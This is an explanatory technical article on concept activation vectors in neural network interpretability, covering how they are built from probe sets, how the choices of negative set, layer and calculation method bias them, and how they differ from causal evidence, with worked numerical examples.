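# Concept Activation Vectors: How to Build, Check and Interpret Them

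## What a concept activation vector is

A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction inside a neural network that corresponds to a concept a person has chosen, such as stripes in a photograph or warmth in a sentence. To find one, an analyst gathers examples that show the concept and examples that don't, runs them through the network, and records the numbers the network computes partway through. The CAV is a direction in those numbers that separates the two groups. The analyst can then use it to score how strongly the concept appears in a new input, with simple arithmetic.

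People want such a score because training, not a programmer, sets the millions or billions of numbers inside a network, and none of them is labelled. A doctor, for example, may want to know whether an image classifier for eye disease responds to the signs a doctor would look for. With a CAV, the doctor can ask this in medical terms, using example pictures to define each sign. It is harder to say what the resulting vector is evidence of, and much of the difficulty comes from the basic definitions.

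### Activations, directions and projections

A network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list produced by the layer before. The list that a layer produces for one input is called the input's activation at that layer, and each number in it is the output of one neuron.

Two numbers specify a point on a sheet of paper, and three specify a point in a room. Similarly, 512 numbers specify a point in a 512-dimensional space, which is the layer's activation space. Nobody can picture this space, but lengths and angles are calculated the same way as in two or three dimensions. Inputs that the network treats alike are near one another in it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a single point lies at varying distances along thousands of directions at once. The projection measures how far the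 point lies along one of them.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, an input's activation is (3, 1, 2), and the CAV is (2, 0, 1). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives the dot product, 6 + 0 + 2 = 8. The dot product depends on the CAV's length, which is arbitrary because doubling every entry of the CAV doubles the dot product without changing the CAV's direction. Dividing by the CAV's length, √5 or about 2.24, removes this dependence and gives the projection, 3.58. Dividing the projection by the activation's length, √14 or about 3.74, gives the cosine similarity, 0.96, which corresponds to an angle of about 17 degrees. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 means that they are at right angles, and −1 means that they point in opposite directions. An activation twice as long, (6, 2, 4), would have twice the projection and the same cosine.

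It is tempting to read 3.58, or 0.96, as "a lot of the concept". Neither number supports that by itself. Many layers replace every negative value with zero (the operation goes by the name ReLU), so their activations have no negative entries. The CAV in the example has none either. Every input to such a layer, whatever it shows, will therefore have a projection of zero or more. The number starts to mean something only beside the projections of inputs that lack the concept. Suppose three of those have activations (3, 1, 0), (2, 4, 1) and (3, 0, 1). Their projections are 2.68, 2.24 and 3.13, with a mean of 2.68, and the original input is 0.89 above that mean, or two standard deviations. That is a difference worth noticing, though a far smaller one than 3.58 seemed to promise. Had the inputs without the concept averaged 3.6, the same projection would have meant nothing. (A real baseline needs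 many more than three inputs.)

### The idea and its roots

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced CAVs in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* as a way to translate between the space a network works in, whose axes are neurons, and the space people think in, whose axes are concepts. To build a CAV for "striped", the analyst collects a positive set of striped pictures and a negative set of random ones (together, the probe set) and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart at one layer. The classifier divides the activation space with a flat boundary, and the CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the striped side. The concept need not be one of the network's output categories, and the pictures need not come from its training data; some of the experiments used 30 images from a search engine. Kim and colleagues then measured how the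 network's output for "zebra" responds to a small step along the stripes CAV, and summarized the responses in a number called the TCAV score. They also warned that a randomly chosen set of pictures still produces a CAV, because the procedure always returns a vector, even if it doesn't correspond to a meaningful concept.

The classifier half of this comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a separate linear classifier, which they called a probe, on the activations of each layer of an image network. They compared probes to thermometers because a probe takes a reading at one spot without changing the model. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last stage they measured. Probes need baselines as much as projections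 do. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on the baseline, and an untrained network can be a surprisingly strong one. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw probe error drop from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random.

The other source of the idea is arithmetic with word vectors. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that, in the word vectors learned by language models of the time, the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. The pattern is less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a popular set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in an early test but under 30% in a larger one.

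Both lines of work rely on the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives its usual form. A feature is a property that the network itself represents, and each feature has its own direction in activation space. An activation is then the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A concept, by contrast, is something a person names and defines with examples. The network may have one matching feature, none, or several that the person has grouped together. Elhage and colleagues would count "cat" and "car" as features but not "cat plus car", yet an analyst could still build a probe set for "cat plus car" and get a CAV from it.

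There is good evidence that some features have their own directions, but almost certainly not all of them do. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which two language models arrange in a circle. A single direction can't represent a circle, because projecting it onto a line makes days from opposite arcs overlap. The wording of the concept matters too. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black piece or white piece" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece or your piece" reached 99%. An analyst who had tried only the colours might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board. Lee and colleagues propose that any claim of linear representation should name the model, the layer, the feature and the data. Claims about CAVs should do the same, because "the stripes direction" is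 always shorthand for a direction in one layer of one network, estimated from one probe set.

### Readable and used

A CAV that separates new examples well shows that the concept can be read from the layer, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that neuroscientists met the same problem. They can decode what kind of object a person is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

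In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They gave some networks only sentence pairs in the past tense, so that tense could not help with the task. A small classifier could still recover tense from those networks' activations with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The range was almost identical for networks trained on mixed tenses. Much of the information seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors, since accuracy fell to 60–63% with randomly initialised ones. The networks retained tense because it was in their input and nothing had removed it.

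More recent experiments intervene on the activations directly. *The Objective Decides* (2026) studies a network that predicts the next state of a physical system. A linear probe could read the system's energy from the network almost perfectly, but changing the value along the decoded direction affected the prediction no more than doing the same along a matched random direction. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could read nesting depth from the activations, but removing the depth direction barely changed performance. Blocking the network's link from a closing bracket back to its matching opener cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen link cut it by about one point. However, further tests suggested that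 the depth and distance directions do help to set up that link, and these were two-layer networks on a toy task. Still, an analyst with only the probe results could not have known that the link mattered so much more.

A concept can also be most readable at a layer where changing it does not affect the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) examines a language model in which an attribute inferred about the conversation partner was most readable at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. The same change made past the network's midpoint recovered most of the effect. The study covers one model and 28 base conversations, so the layer numbers will not carry over, but the result is a reason not to pick a layer by probe accuracy alone.

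*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classes CAVs with probes, as methods that yield correlations until someone combines them with an intervention. It defines a feature as something that changes the model's behaviour when it is changed, so a CAV that hasn't yet been tested with an intervention is at most a candidate for a feature. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since the network may hold it in a form that no linear classifier can read.

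### Superposition, and what people confuse with it

Suppose a layer has two neurons, so its activation space is a plane, and the network represents three features: stripes, grass and fur. Two directions in a plane can be at right angles, but a third cannot be at right angles to both. The most even arrangement puts the three directions 120 degrees apart. The cosine between any two of them is then −0.5, so when an input contains only stripes, its projections onto the grass and fur directions are −0.5 instead of zero. Elhage and colleagues call this interference, and a later step that discards negative values can remove it. However, if all three features are present at equal strength, they cancel and the activation is the same as for an input with none of them, so the arrangement works well only if the features rarely appear together.

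Superposition is when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to do this through ordinary training. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Larger layers can store far more features, because the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, although many researchers treat it as settled.

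Superposition forces some feature directions to overlap, but directions can also overlap because their concepts often appear together in the data. For example, photographs of striped animals often show grass, which anyone can check by counting photographs, without examining a network. People tend to overlook this and attribute any two directions that are not at right angles to superposition.

Now suppose that the network stores the two features at right angles, stripes along (1, 0) and grass along (0, 1), and that grass appears in 80% of the striped pictures and 20% of the others. One common way to calculate a CAV is to subtract the average activation of the negative set from that of the positive set. This gives (1, 0.6), which leans 31 degrees towards grass. A picture of grass without stripes has a projection of 0.51 on this "stripes" CAV, compared with 0.86 for stripes without grass. The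 CAV is entangled, meaning that it is labelled with one concept but also responds to another. Disentanglement is the search for directions that each respond to only one concept. The tilt in this example comes entirely from the choice of pictures, because the network stores the two features at right angles.

Network features themselves can also overlap, even when there are enough dimensions to keep them at right angles. Two features 60 degrees apart on the flat sheet overlap, although the sheet has room for two perpendicular ones. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, studied directions between opposites, such as kind–cruel and beautiful–ugly, in the word vectors of language models. Projections onto these directions had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with people's ratings of the same words. When they moved the vector for "winter" towards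 "beautiful", the model also rated winter as kinder. Across many such pairs, the size of this side effect was proportional to the cosine between the directions. They attribute the overlap to associations in human language and thought rather than to chance in how the model packs features together. Kim and colleagues likewise expected CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, to be far from perpendicular.

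A neuron is called polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Superposition would produce such neurons, but so would a simple rotation. If two features lie at right angles on the flat sheet, each along one neuron's axis, turning both by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though there are still only two features in two dimensions. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons became polysemantic in networks that had at least as many neurons as features.

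## Choosing the examples and the layer

In the example of stripes and grass, the CAV leaned 31 degrees towards grass because of the pictures used to build it. Before calculating a CAV, an analyst chooses which examples show the concept, what to compare them with, which part of the input to read, and which layer to read it from.

### The positive set

The classifier will use whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones. If an analyst collects 50 photographs of horses in fields, it may use the field as well as the horse. The positive examples should therefore share the concept and differ in everything else, which is easiest to arrange with artificial pictures. For *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) built a dataset called Elements, in which every image contains four objects of controlled colour, shape and texture. Their positive images for "red"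 show four red objects with random shapes and textures. Photographs are harder to control. In a CAV comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, "hedge" was among the concepts most similar to "sidewalk", and many of the hedges in the probe set stood beside a path or road.

High accuracy doesn't show that a positive set has isolated its concept, because the classifier may be relying partly on the surroundings. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested this for 148 kinds of object in ResNet-50. They trained an ordinary classifier for each object on 50 positive and 50 negative images, and on new images these averaged 81% accuracy. Then they collected 50 pictures that did not contain the object but that the classifier had wrongly marked as containing it, and trained a second classifier with those as its positive set. The second classifiers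 still averaged 74%, although they were trained without any examples of their concept. Their CAVs had a mean cosine of 0.62 with the ordinary ones, higher than the 0.44 between the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet". Surroundings may not explain the whole result, since some of the pictures that fool a horse classifier may contain something horse-like, such as a cow.

Labels that someone else made for another purpose can cause a subtler version of the same problem. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) sorted skin images by a model's score for "blue-whitish veil", a sign that doctors look for, and compared the top and bottom quarters. The veil is so rare that only 41 of 33,126 images reached a score of 0.5. The two groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in the veil score, but by 1.22 in the score for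 visible blood vessels. A classifier trained to tell the groups apart responded mainly to signs other than the veil. TCAV still gave a positive result for the veil, because its concept examples came from the same labels and had the same flaw.

Rahman and colleagues then paired each high-scoring image with a low-scoring one that had the same diagnosis and similar scores on six other signs. The paired groups differed by 2.14 to 4.17 standard deviations in the intended sign and by at most 0.158 in any other. They used the pairs to train test classifiers, but the same pairing would also suit a probe set. The method balances only what the labels record. When they rescored the pairs with a second labelling model, some of the other signs still differed by up to 0.90 standard deviations.

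### The negative set

Random inputs are the usual negative set. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025), for example, draws them uniformly from the network's training data. Drawing more of them makes the CAV vary less between runs. Random inputs work well when few of them contain the concept. If 40% of them contain it, the concept's contribution to the gap between the two sets' averages shrinks to 60% of what it would be if none did, and everything else that differs between the sets has relatively more influence on the CAV.

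Nicolson and colleagues give a medical example, modelled on an earlier study of skin cancer diagnosis. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, and it ranked a random melanoma above a random other lesion 91% of the time. Their concepts came from a dataset in which experts had labelled structures such as streaks and blood vessels as regular, irregular or absent. They added dark corners, dark borders and rulers as confounders, which might influence the network without being medically relevant. They paired each concept's 70 images with 30 different random negative sets to get 30 CAVs per concept.

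Against random images, the classifiers for the medical concepts reached only 50–65% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Replacing the random images with images that the experts had labelled "absent" raised accuracy to 60–75%. The classifiers for the confounders reached 80–90%, probably because a black corner is much easier to detect than an irregular streak.

The more accurate CAVs made some opposite concepts more similar than expected. Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so their CAVs should have been among the least similar. But they had a small positive cosine of 0.11, while the CAV for regular vascular structures had a cosine of zero or less with every other concept. Several other pairs of opposites showed the same pattern, which disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suspect the shared negative set, since both CAVs were built against images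 without any vascular structures.

A small example shows why this would happen. Suppose one axis of a two-dimensional layer represents whether streaks are present, and the other represents how regular they are. Images without streaks average (0, 0), images with regular streaks average (1, 0.5), and images with irregular streaks average (1, −0.5). Subtracting the shared negative average gives the CAVs (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), whose cosine is 0.6. Both mostly represent "has streaks", and a classifier can separate streaks from no streaks quite accurately without using regularity. CAVs for unrelated concepts can also be similar. If the averages of two positive sets and their shared negative set are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two mean differences have a cosine of 0.5.

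The TCAV scores did not show that anything was wrong with the CAVs. A TCAV score is the share of a class's inputs for which a small step along the CAV raises the output for that class. In the melanoma case, many of the scores for medical concepts agreed across layers, and they were high for the irregular forms, as a dermatologist would hope. They were also similar with either negative set. Someone who had seen only the scores could have concluded that the network reasons somewhat like a doctor. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of medical CAVs could support such a claim, because those in the first set barely separated the concept examples from the negative ones, and those in the second didn't represent the concepts they were named after.

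One remedy is to subtract the irregular average from the regular one. This gives (0, 1), which is unrelated to whether streaks are present. Kim and colleagues call a CAV built from two contrasting concepts a relative CAV. With more than two concepts, the negatives for each can be the examples of all the others, so a "striped" CAV would use striped pictures as positives and dotted and meshed pictures as negatives. *ConEx* (2026), a method for showing which parts of an image matter to a classifier, builds its CAVs this way. However, a relative CAV only compares the concepts and doesn't show whether any of them is present. An image without streaks would have a projection of 0 on (0, 1), halfway between regular and irregular, so an analyst who didn't know the streaks were missing would misread it as a borderline case.

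Research on language models often uses relative CAVs without using the term. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) subtracts the average activation for invalid arguments from the average for valid ones. It sorts the arguments by the model's own verdicts instead of the correct answers, to find what the model treats as valid. An analyst who sorted by the correct answers would get a different direction if the model had made mistakes, and might give it the same name.

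### Where the examples come from

Two good datasets can produce different CAVs for the same concept. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) built CAVs for 32 concepts in one scene-recognition network, first with images from the ADE20k dataset and then with images from Pascal. Both sets of CAVs separated their examples well. On average, a random positive scored above a random negative 92% of the time with ADE20k and 88% with Pascal. But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine of only about 0.08, and for "rock" it was −0.02. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space typically have a cosine about 0.04 away from zero, so in that many dimensions the pairs would have been hardly more alike than chance.

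Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the gap arises because the datasets show different things. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k ones. Some of the gap may also be noise, because many different directions can separate the same examples in a high-dimensional space. Comparing CAVs from two halves of a single dataset would show how much of the gap is noise. The choice of dataset also affects a simpler method that explains a scene by the objects that go with it. With ADE20k, this method explained the network's "hockey arena" output by grandstands and ice rinks, and with Pascal, by playthings and roads.

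"Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations" advises using probe images that resemble the network's training data, and concepts that are easier to learn than the class they are meant to explain. In one of its tests, a linear model recognised bathrooms more reliably than it recognised toilets, showers or bathtubs, so it is doubtful that a network identifies a bathroom by finding a shower first.

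### Where the concept sits in the input

Many image networks are convolutional, meaning that each layer computes the same set of quantities, called channels, at every position in a grid. A layer with a 7 × 7 grid and 2,048 channels produces 100,352 numbers. Kim and colleagues flatten these numbers into one list before training the classifier, so the CAV can have different weights for identical stripes in the top left and bottom right.

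Nicolson and colleagues check this by cutting the CAV back into its grid and calculating the length of the piece at each position, which they call its spatial norm. With two channels, a position whose piece is (3, 4) has a norm of 5, and a position whose piece is (0, 0) contributes nothing to the projection or to the TCAV score. In the melanoma case, the norms for the medical concepts were highest in the middle, where the lesion is. The norms for dark borders were high only along the top, which suggested a bias in the probe images. Flipping the images at random improved the accuracy but barely evened out the norms. One map is not enough evidence, because each random negative set produced a different uneven pattern for "striped" in ImageNet, and only the average over many runs was flat.

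Choosing examples that show a concept in only one position can also test whether a network treats that concept differently in different places. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on a version of Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". They then built one CAV from images with stripes only on the left and another from images with stripes only on the right. For that class, the left-stripes CAV had a high TCAV score, while the right-stripes CAV's score was often indistinguishable from that of random CAVs. An ordinary stripes CAV also scored high, so its score alone would not have shown that the effect of stripes depended on their location.

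If a concept's location in the image doesn't matter, the analyst can remove location information by summing each channel over all positions before training, which reduces the activations from 100,352 numbers to 2,048. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that many of their CAVs for "building" relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps because sky there suggests that a picture was taken outdoors. CAVs trained on the summed channels relied on those corners much less. But summing would be a mistake for a concept like dark corners, which depends mostly on position.

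Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a separate activation for every token, so the corresponding choice is which token's activation to use. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) takes the activation for a concept such as "Jupiter" from the word's own tokens and subtracts the average activation for a list of other words. It contrasts this with an earlier method that puts the word into the request "Tell me about" and uses the last token. Validity belongs to a whole argument rather than to any single word, so *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* uses the last token before the model answers.

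### Which layer

Analysts usually pick a late layer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that the best choice depends on the concept and the network, and that some concepts are easier to find in shallower layers. In Elements, colours were easy to detect at every layer, while shapes and textures were harder to detect in early layers. When Nicolson and colleagues generated images to match a "car" CAV as strongly as possible, the images for early layers of a ResNet-50 contained box-like shapes, and those for later layers contained recognisable parts of cars.

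The last layer is a bad choice for TCAV. In many image networks, only averaging and a linear step come after it, so a small step along the CAV changes the output by the same amount for every image, and the TCAV score of a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. Rahman and colleagues found that 95.8% of the scores from a standard software package, run with default settings, were exactly 0 or 1. Their own version of TCAV found the right concept for 11 of 16 test classifiers, and they attribute part of its weak performance to this problem.

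A CAV's high accuracy doesn't guarantee that moving along it will favour the related output classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers of ResNet-50 where moving along the "dog" CAV did not particularly favour the network's dog-breed classes.

It would be convenient if the choice didn't matter, because CAVs at different layers were the same concept seen at different stages. Nicolson and colleagues worked out what that would require. Let f be the calculation that turns the activations of an earlier layer into those of a later one, and let u and v be the CAVs at the two layers. They are consistent if, for every activation a,

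f(a + u) = f(a) + v.

Adding the concept vector u at the early layer and then running the network must give the same result as running the network and then adding the concept vector v at the late layer. So f(a + u) − f(a) = v, and because v is fixed, this difference must be the same for every activation a. The slope of f must therefore be the same at a + u as at a. If f is smooth, this is possible only when f is a linear function plus a function that repeats every time the activation moves by u.

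A linear f qualifies, but real networks have non-linear steps such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose u is 2 for a single neuron. If the value before ReLU is 3, adding 2 raises the output from 3 to 5, a change of 2. If the value is −1, the output goes from 0 to 1, and if it is −5, the output stays at 0. The same u changes the output by 2, 1 or 0, so no single v works for every input. There is no obvious reason to expect training to produce a function that repeats along exactly the direction of a CAV.

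The condition has to hold for every activation, so a network could violate it by only a negligible amount. Nicolson and colleagues therefore measured the mismatch in ResNet-50, using steps about 1% as long as a typical activation. The stripes CAVs of different layers matched each other better than random CAVs did, but not exactly. A vector they optimised to match as closely as possible didn't match exactly either. They suspect that CAVs at different layers represent different parts of a concept.

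Whether the layers lead to the same conclusion matters more in practice. For each concept and class, Nicolson and colleagues counted the layers with a TCAV score above the level that random CAVs give, usually close to 0.5, and the layers with a score below it. Their agreement score is 1 if every layer falls on the same side and 0 if the layers split evenly. With eight layers, a split of six to two scores 0.5.

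| | Elements | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept–class pairs | 690 | 96 |
| Mean agreement | 0.841 | 0.868 |
| Agreement of 0.5 or below | 23% | 14% |
| Even split | 5.5% | 2.1% |

Eight coin flips would average about 0.27, so the layers agree far more often than they would by chance. Still, an analyst who tests only one layer could well report a direction of effect that results at other layers contradict. In Elements, the "cross" CAV raised the output for "solid red squares" at one layer and lowered it at the next, although the classifiers at both layers were more than 93% accurate. In the melanoma network, rulers seemed to raise the output for malignancy at one layer and lower it at a later one. That later layer is the network's last block, where TCAV scores are least informative, so this contradiction may be less serious than it looks.

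### One CAV for all layers

*ICON decomposition* (2026) lists disagreement between adjacent layers among the main weaknesses of CAV scores. In *GCAV*, He, Sinha and colleagues (2025) try to remove this disagreement by merging the layers' CAVs into one. They first compress the CAVs to a common length, because layers differ in size. Next, they train a small network to bring the compressed CAVs for the same concept together and push CAVs made from random images away. Another network then merges the concept's compressed CAVs into a single global CAV. From this, they reconstruct a CAV for each layer, which they use to calculate TCAV scores as usual.

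The experiment used 50 images per concept and ten random negative sets of 50 images each. Scores from the global CAV varied much less across layers. For "striped" and the class "zebra" in GoogleNet, an image classifier, the standard deviation across layers fell from 0.185 to 0.042, and for "dotted" from 0.218 to 0.019. The global CAV also resisted tampering better. Altering the dotted pictures to look striped to the network raised the ordinary score at one layer from 0.52 to 0.96, while the global CAV's score rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

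However, the merging network is trained to minimise the variance of these scores across layers, so their steadiness is partly a result of the training objective. A second term in the objective keeps the result close to the original CAVs, and by default it has a third of the weight. When the two terms had equal weight, the standard deviation for "striped" was 0.172, almost as high as without the method. When the second term was removed, the scores fell to about 0.5 at every layer, which made them consistent but uninformative. If different layers hold different parts of a concept, a global CAV loses useful information about those differences. It may be a useful summary, but the separate scores for each layer should be reported beside it.

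### A checklist

- List what the positive examples have in common besides the concept, and find negative examples that have those things too.
- Try more than one kind of negative set. If opposites come out more alike than unrelated concepts, suspect a shared negative set and build a relative CAV.
- Use images or text that resemble the network's training data, and repeat the work with a second source if one exists.
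- For images, average the spatial norms over many runs, and sum over positions unless position is part of the concept. For text, record which token the activation came from.
- Test several layers, leave out the last one if only linear steps follow it, and report any disagreement.

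## Calculating the direction

After choosing the examples and the layer, the analyst can calculate a CAV from the positive and negative activations in two ways: by training a linear classifier to separate them and taking its weights, or by subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one. On the same data, the two methods can give directions more than 30 degrees apart. The classifier's weights are usually better for recognising the concept, while the difference between the averages is usually closer to how an activation changes when the concept is added.

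### Classifier-weight CAVs

A linear classifier gives each activation a the score

s = w · a + b,

where w holds one weight per neuron and b is a constant. A positive score means "concept present". The CAV is w divided by its own length, and it is perpendicular to the boundary where s = 0.

Training looks for the w and b that minimise

average loss over the probe set + λ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖ is the length of w and λ is a number that the analyst chooses. The loss measures how badly a score fits the example's label t, which is +1 for a positive example and −1 for a negative one. The common classifiers differ in their loss:

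| Classifier | Loss for one example | Positive example with s = 0.4 | Positive example with s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (SVM) | max(0, 1 − ts) | 0.60 | 0 |
| Logistic regression | log(1 + e^(−ts)) | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Ridge regression | (t − s)² | 0.36 | 4 |

An SVM, the usual choice for CAVs, calculates w from only the support vectors, which are the examples near the boundary or on the wrong side of it. In logistic regression every example affects w, but those well clear of the boundary on the correct side have little effect. Ridge regression fits each score to the example's label, so it penalises a very obviously striped picture for scoring above its label, even though the picture is classified correctly. However, its solution has a direct formula and is quick to calculate. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) also tests the lasso, which replaces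 ridge regression's penalty on large weights with one that sets many weights to exactly zero.

The penalty λ‖w‖² is needed because a layer usually has far more neurons than the probe set has examples. With 120 images and 100,352 numbers per image, infinitely many boundaries separate the two sets perfectly, and the penalty selects one with a short w. Without it, logistic regression would never converge, because making w longer would always reduce the loss slightly. Accuracy on the training examples is almost uninformative when perfect separation is this easy, so the analyst should measure accuracy or AUROC (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) on held-out examples.

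### Mean-difference CAVs

The alternative needs no training. If ā₊ is the average activation of the positive set and ā₋ that of the negative set, the CAV is

v = ā₊ − ā₋,

divided by its length.

Pahde and colleagues derive this formula by predicting the activation from the label, the reverse of what a classifier does. They fit a ≈ th + c, where a is the activation, t is the label, and h and c are vectors. Each entry of the best-fitting h is the covariance of one neuron's activation with the label, divided by the variance of the label. If the labels are 1 and 0 and a share p of the examples are positive, the covariance is p(1 − p)(ā₊ − ā₋) and the variance is p(1 − p), so h is the mean difference. The covariance version also works with graded labels, such as ratings of how warm a sentence sounds. Pahde and colleagues call h a pattern-CAV and a vector of classifier weights a filter-CAV.

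Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues (2025), in *FastCAV*, subtract the average of both sets together, ā_all, instead of the negative average. With n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples,

ā₊ − ā_all = n₋ / (n₊ + n₋) × (ā₊ − ā₋).

The fraction changes only the length, so FastCAV always points in the same direction as the mean-difference CAV. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) lists the two as separate methods, but their vectors are identical once both are scaled to length one.

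FastCAV's main advantage is speed. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared it with SVMs in eight image networks, using 60 images per concept and 60 random ones, and found it 46.4 times faster on average and up to 63.6 times faster. In one network, the layer before the output produces 1,064,448 numbers per image, and FastCAV cut the time to compute a single CAV there from 312 seconds to 6. Its advantage over ridge regression was smaller in a separate run on ResNet-50, where FastCAV took 0.016 seconds, ridge regression 0.31 and the SVM 2.9.

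FastCAV's average accuracy on new images was within three percentage points of the SVM's in every network where both methods finished. But the gap exceeded 25 points in 2.8% of cases, and FastCAV was the more accurate method in most of those. In one exception, a CAV in a late layer of a vision transformer, the SVM reached 95% and FastCAV 55%, hardly better than guessing.

Schmalwasser and colleagues show that an SVM and the mean difference should agree if the activations in each set form a round, bell-shaped cloud and nearly all the examples are support vectors. An SVM's w is a weighted sum of the support vectors, with positive examples added and negative ones subtracted. If every example had the same weight and the sets were equal in size, that sum would point along the mean difference. In ResNet-50, 77% of the concept images and 98% of the random ones were support vectors, so the second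 condition is roughly true. The first is much less realistic. The average cosine between the two kinds of CAV was 0.81 to 0.90, depending on the network. Schmalwasser and colleagues call this high, which it is for vectors with hundreds of thousands of entries, but it still corresponds to an angle of 26 to 36 degrees.

### Why good weights can point the wrong way

Brain researchers met this problem first, when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings and wanted to read the weights as a map of where the brain handles a task. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) explain which methods allow this reading. Their companion paper, *Parameter interpretation, regularization and source localization in multivariate linear models* (2014), distinguishes forward models, which express the recordings as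 a function of the underlying brain process, from backward models, which estimate the process from the recordings. A classifier is a backward model. Its weights depend on the noise as well as the signal, so a sensor that picks up only noise can receive a large weight.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons. Stripes raise the first neuron's average activation by 2 and leave the second's unchanged, so the difference in means is (2, 0). Both neurons also vary with the picture's brightness, which is unrelated to stripes. This noise has a variance of 1 in each neuron and a correlation of 0.8 between them.

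The second neuron holds no information about stripes, but it shows how much of the first neuron's value is probably due to brightness. Subtracting some of it therefore makes stripes easier to detect, much as noise-cancelling headphones use a microphone that picks up only the noise. To find out how much to subtract, give the first neuron a weight of 1 and the second a weight of k. The gap between the average scores of the two sets is 2 whatever k is. The variance of the scores within each set is

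1 + 1.6k + k²,

which is lowest at k = −0.8, where it equals 0.36. The standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6, so the gap grows from 2 standard deviations to 3.33. If the noise is bell-shaped, this raises the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99.

A linear discriminant, the classifier that maximises this ratio of gap to spread, therefore has weights along (1, −0.8). This direction is 39 degrees away from (2, 0), the change that stripes make to the activation. The classifier detects stripes very well, but its weights describe how to detect them when brightness varies, rather than how stripes change the activation.

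The difference matters when the analyst asks whether the model's output depends on stripes. Suppose the output is simply the value of the second neuron, so its gradient, the rate at which it changes with each neuron, is (0, 1). Adding stripes to a picture has no effect on it. The sensitivity is the dot product of the gradient and the CAV. At length one, the classifier CAV is (0.78, −0.62), which gives

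0 × 0.78 + 1 × (−0.62) = −0.62.

The analyst would wrongly conclude that stripes lower the output for every picture, because brightness raises the output and the classifier subtracted brightness. The mean-difference CAV is (1, 0), which correctly gives a sensitivity of 0.

The TCAV score would not show this contrast, because both CAVs in the example have a score of 0. The score counts only positive sensitivities, so, as Schnoor and colleagues point out, zero and negative values both contribute nothing. With real data, the mean difference would never be exactly (1, 0), and its score would switch between 0 and 1 depending on which side of zero the second entry fell. The sizes of the sensitivities are therefore worth reporting too.

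Multiplying the linear discriminant's weights by the noise covariance undoes the tilt. The first entry becomes 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.36 and the second becomes 0.8 × 1 + 1 × (−0.8) = 0, so the result points along the first neuron again.

Pahde and colleagues prove that logistic regression also favours a tilted vector if that vector gives the same average scores with less spread, and that SVMs do so once there are enough examples. The two-neuron example gives the linear discriminant an advantage, because it assumes that the analyst knows the noise exactly. A layer with 100,352 neurons has about five billion variances and covariances, too many to estimate well from 120 images. In the ResNet-50 tests of Schmalwasser and colleagues, a linear discriminant reached 72% accuracy, against 89% for FastCAV and 93% for ridge regression. In one vision transformer, though, it was the most accurate method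 they tried.

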